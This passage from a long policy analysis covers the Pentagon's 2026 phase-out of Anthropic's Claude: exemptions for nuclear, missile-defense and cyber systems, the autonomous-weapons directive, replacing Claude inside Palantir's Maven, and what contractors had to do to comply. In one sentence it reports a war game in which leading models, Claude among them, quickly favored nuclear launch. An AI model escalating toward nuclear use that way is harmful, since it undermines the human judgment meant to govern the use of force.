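The Pentagon's best answer is that it was managing a transition. Removing a tool during a war is also dangerous, because a commander who loses Claude before its replacement works may miss an attack. A risk that would be unacceptable permanently can still be worth taking for a few months under close supervision. Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month just to begin the switch supports this view. So does Michael's remark to Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless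 of the dispute with Anthropic.

This is a good defense of the 180 days but a less convincing one of the exemptions, which would begin when the transition was supposed to be over and had no stated end. A required phase-out date, like the one in Section 889, would have answered most of the objection.

The mitigation plans also raise a legal difficulty, because Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available before excluding a supplier under either Section 3252 or Section 4713. A plan that made Claude safe enough for a critical mission looks very much like a less intrusive measure. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that it can closely supervise a handful of exempted systems but not thousands of contractors. However, Judge Lin found no sign in the Section 3252 record that the Pentagon had considered any alternative to exclusion.

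Davies eased the tension when she dropped the finding of unacceptable risk from the April memo. Giving extra time to a mission that cannot switch by the deadline is normal in an ordinary change of supplier.

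## Nuclear, missile-defense and cyber systems

Davies wanted Anthropic's AI removed first from systems used for critical missions, including nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, Alper and CBS News reported. This order follows from the danger she described, because an adversary who could exploit a flaw in Claude would do the most harm in a system that warns of a missile attack or helps to aim a weapon. Such systems also tend to take the longest to change, which is another reason to start early.

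Davies's examples don't show where Claude was running; that takes other evidence. She was writing to every command and agency in the department, and a CIO who didn't know whether Claude was used in or around any nuclear system would still have had good reason to put nuclear systems first. "Supporting critical missions" is also a broad description that covers both a spare-parts database for missile silos and the network that carries a launch order. The risk depends heavily on what Claude was doing in each system.

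### Control, analysis and support

A language model could do three kinds of work around these weapons. It could control a weapon, deciding on a launch or an intercept without a person choosing the target. It could analyze information for a person who then decides. Or it could do support work, such as summarizing maintenance records, writing software or drafting planning documents.

The rule on human control is strictest for nuclear weapons. In February a senior defense official said it remained Pentagon policy to have a "human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). The official added that no policy under consideration would let AI make that decision. Britain, France and China have made similar pledges.

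That policy covers only the decision itself, so a model could still help choose targets or advise on how fast to respond. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the newspaper that the harder question is how much AI will influence the person who decides. In a recent war game at King's College London, many leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favored launching.

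The main rule for weapons in general is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same mistake about the previous version, which neither required a human in the loop nor banned autonomous weapons.

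The Pentagon has never formally defined that phrase. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

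Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the development stage. The weapons must also pass realistic tests, and the people responsible for them must be able to audit and explain the technology. That would be hard with a language model in control of a weapon, since the Pentagon itself describes such models as black boxes.

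The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not prohibit a unit from using a model to look for vulnerabilities in an enemy network, summarize intelligence reports or plan maintenance, although the law of war and other Pentagon rules may still apply.

These rules may be about to change. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum giving Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the directive (Breaking Defense, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026). Jack Shanahan, who founded the military AI program Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies if it cut testing short or weakened human judgment. The 2023 version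 was in force during the contract talks and when Davies wrote her memo.

### The public evidence on Claude

Claude's best-documented military role was analysis. A source familiar with its use told CBS News that it mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports, summarized them and pointed out patterns faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war. He said AI was doing work that used to take days, with a human still involved.

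Claude's use in cyber warfare is the best documented of the three areas Davies put first. Anthropic named cyber operations among Claude's military uses, and its terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has said which units used Claude for cyber operations or what it did for them.

The NSA may use versions of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, on an "experimental" basis, officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency was using it to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed official said shutting it down would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks goes well beyond the defensive patching Michael had described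 in May. Breaking Defense noted that Trump's June memorandum allows waivers for pressing needs and that the NSA reportedly has one.

There is no public evidence that Claude has been used in a working missile-defense system. Discussion focused on future uses, especially in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in space. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire at the warhead. This would count as analysis if an operator approved each shot; otherwise, the AI would be controlling the weapons. A general-purpose language model seems a poor choice for steering an interceptor, because that requires specialized software that reacts in fractions of a second.

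The public record on nuclear weapons is even thinner. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, partnered with Anthropic on a detection tool. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) says the tool is meant to spot people who use AI to acquire nuclear-weapons knowledge for nefarious ends. The tool guards against misuse of AI and is not part of a weapon, and Davies has no authority over the Energy Department. No public document shows Claude in nuclear command and control, in a warhead or in a delivery system. Claude may have done support work for nuclear units, as it did elsewhere in the military, but there is no public evidence of that either.

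### The missile question in the contract talks

Although nobody has shown that Claude was defending the country against missiles, a hypothetical missile attack did much to sour the negotiations. Michael asked whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would stop the military from using Claude to intercept missiles heading for the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange. Michael later gave his own version to Pirate Wires and on a podcast, which SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* covered. The accounts differ:

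| Account | The threat | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti | Hypersonic missiles, raised in early December | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defense official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | An intercontinental ballistic missile, raised in January | Call us and we would work it out |
| Michael, in Pirate Wires | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but "just call me" each time |
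| Michael's podcast interview, in SecurityWeek | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to act | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |
| Anthropic's spokesman, in Albergotti | Missile attack in general | The claim about asking permission is "patently false"; every draft contract allowed missile defense |

The early December date is probably right, because it matches the 4 December meeting that Michael later described under oath. He told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account, though he didn't name them.

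Someone at that meeting may well have suggested a phone call, but Michael did not mention one when he said on a podcast that Anthropic granted the exception. Amodei also told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defense. If Anthropic has described its drafts accurately, the terms it was proposing by the time Hegseth issued his ultimatum would not have hindered the defense against an incoming missile.

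Michael's more lasting complaint was that he had to ask for exceptions at all. He had also raised the case of a drone swarm attacking a base at night while the soldiers slept, and Anthropic agreed to an exception for that too. He concluded that he could not foresee every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. A Pentagon official likewise told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

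### Is an automated interceptor "lethal autonomous warfare"?

An interceptor that selects a missile and fires at it without an operator's decision is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though its target is a machine. It is less clear whether such a weapon is lethal. A missile has no crew, so a successful intercept need not kill anyone, but a system that mistook an airliner for a missile could kill hundreds of people.

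Anthropic's limit was aimed at weapons that act with no human involved, so it arguably would not cover an interceptor whose operator is watching and can stop it. With 90 seconds to act, though, that operator might have little time to do more than watch. It is therefore unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes interceptors, and it made sense for Anthropic to offer an explicit exception. Sources familiar with the company's view described the exception to Albergotti as a carveout for weapons that the terms otherwise prohibited, which suggests that Anthropic also thought the limit could cover interceptors. Its other limit, on mass surveillance, does not apply, because tracking an incoming missile does not involve collecting information about Americans.

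In an email to Amodei, Michael wrote that there was "no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", as quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). But the Pentagon's own directive makes a similar distinction by waiving the senior review for some autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.

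The laser that Michael imagined protecting a base from drones while its troops sleep would fit that exemption almost exactly. Golden Dome fits it less well, because the exemption covers local defense, not a shield over a whole country. A fully automatic Golden Dome would need senior approval, but the directive would not forbid it.

So a rule can cover defensive weapons in advance without listing every scenario or requiring a call to the supplier. Michael still had a reasonable objection. Pentagon officials review a weapon that falls outside the directive's exemption, whereas one outside Anthropic's exception would have stayed off limits until the company agreed to change the contract.

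### Why removal is harder in these systems

How hard it is to remove Claude depends on what it is used for. If it only summarizes documents, a unit can switch to another approved model and check that the summaries are good enough. If it were part of a weapon, the directive would require any changes made after the weapon's initial operational tests to be tested. An autonomous weapon whose algorithms had changed substantially could also need a new senior review, before development and again before fielding. Completing these tests and reviews within 180 days would be difficult. Most known uses of Claude are of the easier kind.

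Accreditation, the formal approval to run software on a particular network, can delay even a simple replacement. Anthropic's facility clearance had taken 18 months. In March, according to SecurityWeek, Michael said that some of the competitors that had accepted the Pentagon's terms still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an official later boasted that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official did not say on which network, and if it was unclassified, the four days would be little guide to how long the same work takes on a classified one.

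Isolation also makes Claude harder to remove. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is in a national security system. The company can't switch it off from outside, so Pentagon staff or cleared contractors have to remove it. But Claude's classified users reached it through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software, Albergotti reported, so a change on either platform could cut off many users at once. Any tool that a unit had built around Claude would still need its own repairs and tests.

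Outsiders can do little to check the results. Officials said that by August, close to 100 percent of the military systems that once used the government version of Claude had switched to other models. They gave no breakdown by mission, so the figure does not show whether any of those systems supported nuclear weapons or missile defense.

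## Replacing Claude in Maven and on classified networks

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the only military system for which outsiders can follow the move away from Claude in some detail. Mathews (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

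### Claude's work in Maven and the Iran war

Maven gathers intelligence from many sources onto a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite and drone video and mark each one with a yellow box, and a human analyst checks the label. On the same screen, the user can then pick a target, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel, and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

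Most of this existed before late 2024, when Claude arrived through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), the software that connects language models to the rest of Maven. AIP let users question the system in ordinary English, have it analyze uploaded documents, and build assistants and small automated tools without writing code. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. Some of the work was clerical, such as searching the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

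Accounts differ on how much Claude helped choose targets. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing the *Washington Post*, said that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, wrote that the combined system could also review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argued that Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface that coordinated Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets.

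These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The *Post* described what the whole system produced, while Defense One asked which part produced it. Both descriptions fit if an officer asks for Iranian missile batteries in order of importance, and Claude passes the request to a ranking program and reports the answer. But which part did the ranking matters a good deal for removing Claude. Nearly any capable model could relay a list, but if Claude ranked the targets itself, its replacement might order them differently, and someone would have to check whether the new order was better or worse.

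Claude contributed little or nothing to Maven's most striking measured gain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq-war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Language models may have added to that gain later. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, estimated that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The estimate covers language models in general, not just Claude.

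The Iran war began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, which reproduces the opening of the *Post*'s report, noted that the Pentagon might find Claude hard to give up. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said that about a thousand potential targets were processed a day, a figure that does not count strikes. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reported that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and there is no public count of the strikes involving Claude.

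A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not recorded the change. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare, drawing on Central Command's preliminary assessment, wrote that the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision, and Defense One blamed a process that picked targets faster than people could verify them. None of these accounts attributes the mistake to Claude, and a replacement model using the same outdated record could easily have repeated it.

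### How to take a language model out

The quickest step is to switch the model that the platform calls. AIP sends a user's request to a language model and displays the answer, so in principle an engineer only has to point it at a different model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models", and puts the time at minutes. But the switch is only that quick if another model is already installed on the same classified network, and in early March there wasn't one.

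Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, tend to be tuned to one model. So do workflows, which chain several such tasks together so that they run automatically. A prompt that produces a table with Claude may produce three paragraphs with a competing model, and the workflow breaks if the next program in the chain expects a table. Reuters reported on 19 March, in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, that Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

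Someone then has to test the new outputs against the old ones, because a workflow can run without an error message and still give worse answers. This testing is slow for intelligence work, where there may be no agreed right answer to compare with.

The replacement also needs accreditation before it can handle classified data. One contractor told Reuters this could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security company RunSafe, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on classified systems "takes months and months and months".

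The last step is retraining the users. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too much, and she expected the risk to rise slightly during the switch. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so operators who had learned where to double-check Claude would keep checking those places while the new model went wrong somewhere else. Power users, who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude, were the most exposed.

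| Step | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the model | Another model already installed on the network | Minutes |
| Rewrite prompts and workflows | Finding and rebuilding whatever developers tuned to Claude | Probably days for a simple prompt, far longer for parts of Maven |
| Retest outputs | Comparing answers on real tasks | The Pentagon's user tests ran for more than two months |
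| Accredit the replacement | Security review for classified use | Months; 12 to 18 for a whole system, by Saunders's estimate |
| Retrain users | Learning where the new model fails | Months, with no clear end |

Saunders's estimate was too long for Maven, if the Pentagon's account of the switch is right. This is probably because only the model inside Maven changed, which is a smaller job than replacing the whole system. The Pentagon also grants its own accreditations, so it can speed them up when its leaders insist.

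Kahn said the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting on its own, and that it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. This also suggests that Claude would be far easier to replace than a program that other systems depend on to act.

### The migration, March to September

The Pentagon began testing rival models to replace Claude at the beginning of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a senior official told Bloomberg in a report that The Star ran as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Counting from Hegseth's post on X, that was 2 March, the day before he signed the formal determination. The department had 25 of its "power users" test the models to find out which ones they liked best.

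On 17 March, Bloomberg Government reported that the department was pursuing several models at once, and that Cameron Stanley estimated it would take more than a month just to begin the switch. That month, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other language models in future.

Reuters found considerable reluctance below the leadership. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended, and contractors were debating whether to phase out Claude in a way they could quickly reverse. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but called the change wasteful. A chief information officer at an unnamed federal agency planned to delay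 in the hope of a settlement before the six months were up. Staff who expected Claude to return had little reason to dismantle what they had built with it, which may help explain why the last part of the removal took so long.

Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that on 1 May, about six weeks after Stanley's estimate, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. CSIS wrote after the deals that it was still unclear which of these companies' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Bloomberg reported in late May that tests of possible replacements were continuing. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which summarized Bloomberg's report on 8 June, said the models being tested were from OpenAI, Google and xAI and that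 the choice of a successor was unsettled.

On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the switch in Maven had finished "months ago". If Michael and Bloomberg were both right, Maven probably switched in June or July, within a few weeks of the end of testing. That would be fast by Pentagon standards, but possible if engineers had been installing and accrediting the candidates while users tested them.

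### What users thought of the replacements

Michael praised the replacements, telling Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". He said each model had different strengths depending on the mission.

Users and contractors who spoke for themselves in March had been much less keen to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor said career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". These complaints came before most users could have tried the alternatives on classified work, and competitors released better models over the summer. Grok can also be both faster and less consistent.

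However, the comparison Michael reported was uneven. Axios had found that by late April the Pentagon was running Claude without its latest updates, so users who compared a new ChatGPT with Claude over the summer were probably using a version of Claude that was several months old. Their preference is a good reason to be content with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT compares with the updated Claude the Pentagon could have had. Michael, who made the preference public, had also led the failed negotiations.

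Nobody has published the results of the test with 25 users. Even a strong result for one model would show only that experienced users preferred working with it, not how often each model misread intelligence reports.

Officials at a defense conference in September gave Vincent a more mixed picture of military AI in general. One had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another, who paid for Claude at home, warned against overselling the department's progress. But both were describing GenAI.mil, the unclassified network, which Claude had never joined, so the removal did not cause their frustration with it.

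### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Its own sources also said that Claude had still been in Maven a week earlier, which is hard to square with Michael's statement that Maven had moved months before. Other accounts add to the confusion:

| Account | Claim | Knowledge and interest |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Close to 100 percent of affected systems had switched by August | Inside the department, but unnamed; the claim made the order look like a success |
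| Michael on 10 September, in Vincent | About 90 percent moved; Maven "months ago" | Access to reports from across the department; a smooth exit would vindicate him |
| The BBC's sources | Claude still in Maven about a week before 5 October | Unnamed, so hard to judge |
| The BBC, 5 October | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products | A news organization with no stake in the dispute |
| Shyam Sankar of Palantir, 11 October | Already replaced, with no operational impact | Knows Maven from the inside; Palantir sells the ability to switch models |

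The first two accounts may use different measures. A system can count as "switched" once its main functions use a new model, even if some of the work on it still goes through Claude, so the share of systems switched would be higher than the share of work. Neither the officials nor Michael explained what their percentage measured.

A similar difference could explain the conflicting accounts of Maven. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reported that the people who build AI applications on Palantir's software choose which model to use. Most of Maven could therefore have moved to ChatGPT in the early summer while Claude stayed installed and a few old workflows kept using it. Michael would then have been right about most of the work, and the BBC's sources would have been right that Claude was still there. Alternatively, Michael may have exaggerated,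 or the sources may have generalized from one command that was running late. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is correct, but leftover workflows seem the most likely, because many staff had been putting off the change in March.

The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was embedded in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC story. The summary puts the delay at about two months, although the end of August was only five weeks before the BBC's report. If the National Security Agency was still using Mythos, as officials had earlier said it might, "stopped" cannot apply to the whole department.

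### Cost, lost performance and reliance on one supplier

Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made his claim of no operational impact in an interview on CBS's *Face the Nation*. He said the Pentagon was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He is well placed to know whether Maven kept working, but he also has a commercial reason to say that it did. He told the same interviewer that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, and a painful switch at its most famous customer would undercut that pitch. In March, when Palantir still depended on Claude, he sounded less relaxed about the dispute, saying "I hope we can find a way to resolve it" in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026).

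There is some evidence of lost performance, all of it from the first weeks. An official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were doing some of that work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers were unhappy about losing Claude Code, and some stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Saunders spoke of a "substantial cost" and a loss of productivity. These people liked Claude and had invested work in it, so they may have been inclined to stress the damage. Going back to a spreadsheet is still a concrete loss, though it could easily have been temporary. No comparable account from the summer or autumn has appeared, and no mission is publicly known to have failed because Claude was gone. The total cost of the migration has not been made public.

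Sankar's statement can therefore be true of military operations in October even if it wasn't true of office work in March. Figures from before and after the switch would make it easier to believe. He did offer one comparison, that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, but that measures the effect of AI as a whole, not the effect of changing the model inside Maven.

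Michael argued that relying on a single model was a mistake in itself. If that model had been Gemini, he said, or another that failed to keep up with the best, soldiers would have been stuck with an inferior tool in an industry where the lead changes every month. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) had reported in March on Michael's account of how defense leaders came to see that Anthropic was indispensable and that they could lose access to it. A senior official who sympathized with the developers' frustration over Claude Code similarly told Reuters that they should not depend on one tool.

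He is surely right about this, and most of Anthropic's defenders could agree. The Pentagon came to rely on Anthropic largely because the company reached the classified networks first, and Michael himself said he could not simply "turn on a few other models" there. But his argument supports adding suppliers, which the Pentagon could have done while keeping Claude. Running several models also costs more than running one, because each needs its own accreditation and testing, and users have to learn each model's weaknesses.

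The Pentagon has meanwhile become more dependent on Palantir, which connects those models to its data. On 9 March, three days after Davies signed her memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent item in the defense budget. The department then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system in fiscal year 2027. If the Pentagon and Palantir disagreed over terms, switching the model inside Maven would not resolve the dispute.

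## What defense contractors had to do

The Pentagon could not get rid of Claude by clearing only its own networks, because contractors had built the model into products they sold to the military. An analyst whose workstation no longer had Claude might still use a supplier's planning tool that sent every question to it. The order covered contractors for this reason, which the D.C. Circuit accepted in September. The judges found ample support for treating Claude as a risk in military information systems, whether the department or its contractors had put it there.

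That argument is strong for software that runs on Pentagon networks or feeds them data. It is weaker for a tool that a contractor's programmers use in their own office, because people can test the finished code before delivering it. It doesn't apply to what the same contractor sells to a hospital. Government lawyers also argued that the Pentagon's ordinary buying powers would not address the risk of having Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Judge Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his risk memorandum.

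### How far each ban reached

Contractors faced three easily confused bans that differed in scope. Hegseth's post of 27 February was the broadest. It forbade companies that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which covered even a cloud company that rented Claude to hospitals. Several law firms warned clients that the consequences could be far-reaching and suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

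Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this part of the post, and Judge Lin ruled it unlawful in August. But Hegseth never withdrew it. At a hearing in March, his lawyers would not agree to an order blocking it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it. Cautious contractors therefore had a reason to comply.

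Congress can pass a ban this wide, as it did against Huawei equipment, but Hegseth had no comparable law for Anthropic. JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban* points out that the Huawei law, Section 889, covers all of a contractor's operations, including purely commercial work.

Davies's ban was narrower, since it covered only work on defense contracts, but she included every such contract, however ordinary the work.

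The two statutes behind the designations differ in scope. Section 3252 covers only national security systems, and its regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Government lawyers told Judge Lin that the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon job, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

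Section 4713 covers information technology in general, including systems that process controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret) and products in which the software is only incidental. Mayer Brown (2026) told clients in March that Hegseth's letter limited the designation to Pentagon purchases. A standard clause in nearly all federal contracts puts the law into effect. The clause applies to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, and contractors must pass it on to all their subcontractors.

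| Ban | What it covered | When it applied (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post | All business with Anthropic | From 27 February; blocked from 2 April; ruled unlawful 27 August |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | From 4 March; blocked from 2 April; ruled unlawful 27 August |
| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic products used in performing Pentagon contracts | From 4 March; upheld 25 September |
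| March and April memos | Anthropic products in any defense contract work | From 6 March, once someone wrote the ban into the contract; final deadline 29 September |

On 10 March, contractors had to take all four into account. From 2 April, only the Section 4713 designation and the April memo applied, and both were in force at the deadline.

Even the Section 4713 designation was not entirely clear. The 2018 act gives the government two ways to restrict purchases. An exclusion or removal order can bar a product from all of an agency's purchases, but only after an interagency council recommends it and the supplier gets 30 days' notice. A "covered procurement action" excludes a supplier from a particular purchase or class of purchases. Hegseth used the procurement action but applied it to everything the Pentagon buys.

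Four technology trade associations argued in the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was getting the effect of a removal order without following the procedure for one (Wolff, Das and colleagues, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). Whether the Pentagon had followed that procedure mattered to contractors because the standard clause centers on formal orders under the act. In July, Mayer Brown still wrote only that the designation "may trigger" duties under that clause (*DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live*, 2026).

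Anthropic lost that case in September, and on 13 October it asked the full court to rehear it. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Notice, inventory, removal and certification

Davies had allowed 30 days for notices and 180 days for written confirmation, but in practice the timing depended on the customer. Wolff and colleagues wrote on 22 April that some contractors had only days or weeks to start, because a contracting officer could ask for a written statement under each contract. Other companies seem to have heard nothing until the summer.

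After receiving a notice, a company first had to find out where it used Claude. Mayer Brown advised sorting the uses into three groups: work done directly under a Pentagon contract, business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial activity. The search could be hard because software makers build on one another's products. A contractor might buy a document-search program without knowing that it sent each query to Claude.

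Where the standard clause applied, contractors also had to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, at least every three months for new orders. If they found a banned product in their contract work, they had to report it within three business days and then plan how to reduce the risk. They might also have to wait for the Pentagon to change the contract before removing the banned product, since a company that replaces part of what it sells may no longer be delivering what it promised.

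Companies bidding for new work could redesign their product or ask for a waiver under the clause. Asking for a waiver was of little use, because Davies's March memo "prohibits waivers", as Wolff and colleagues quote it. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and a contractor could not request one for itself.

Finally, contractors had to sign a form, and the forms varied widely. Some had a box to tick, while others were long questionnaires covering a company's suppliers and any plans to adopt Claude later. Larger contractors often wrote their own forms for their subcontractors. On one kind of form, a company had to either certify that a comprehensive audit of itself and its suppliers had found no Anthropic products or attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Mayer Brown reported that a company with multiple customers could receive several conflicting forms in the same week.

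### The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice

On 9 July, for example, the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic in their systems by 1 August and remove it all by 1 September. The laboratory set the early date partly to leave time for modifying contracts, according to Breaking Defense.

Contractors reported their own use of Claude through a Microsoft-hosted online form that anyone could open. Those that had answered an earlier request could ignore the notice. The results depended heavily on how thoroughly each company searched, so a company with good records might well report more use than a careless one.

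The laboratory covered products and services from Anthropic and its "subordinate, subsidiaries, or affiliated offices or entities". This wording is obviously meant to stop Anthropic from supplying the same model under another company's name. In federal contracting, "affiliated" usually means that one company controls the other or that the same owner controls both. On that reading, a cloud provider does not become an affiliate by reselling Claude. This gives contractors only limited help, because Claude is still Anthropic's product when another company sells it.

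The breadth of the search was more troublesome. Breaking Defense reported that contractors had to look everywhere in their systems, which would include a marketing department that had never worked on a defense contract. By July, the government had conceded that such use was allowed. The sensible response, and roughly the one Mayer Brown recommended, was to report what the company used on Air Force work and say plainly that it intended to keep using Claude elsewhere.

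Contractors also had to act before they knew whether the order would survive in court. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic five days before the laboratory's September date, but her ruling covered only the post and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation more than three weeks after that date. Breaking Defense had warned in July that a loss for the government could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the work.

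### An example: one subcontractor, three uses of Claude

A hypothetical company with 60 employees makes software for scheduling aircraft repairs. A larger contractor includes the software in a system for the Air Force. When a mechanic types a question, the software sends it to Claude through a commercial cloud service. The company's programmers also used Claude to write part of the code. Two airlines use the same software.

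| Part of the business | At the deadline | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to Claude in the Air Force version | Must go | The company uses Claude to perform a defense contract |
| The cloud service itself | May stay | It can supply another company's model |
| Calls to Claude in the airline version | May stay | The airlines' work is outside the defense contract |
| Using Claude to write new code for the Air Force | Should stop | This is probably also use in performing the contract |
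| Code that Claude helped write earlier | Unclear | The code is the company's own, but Claude helped produce it |
| Using Claude to draft invoices for the Air Force job | Unclear | Billing supports the contract but is not part of the product |

In the Air Force version, getting Claude through a cloud service does not exempt the company, because the test is whether it uses Claude on the job. The cloud service would have mattered if only the Section 3252 designation applied, because Anthropic is the cloud provider's supplier here and not a formal subcontractor. A repair schedule also may not be part of a national security system.

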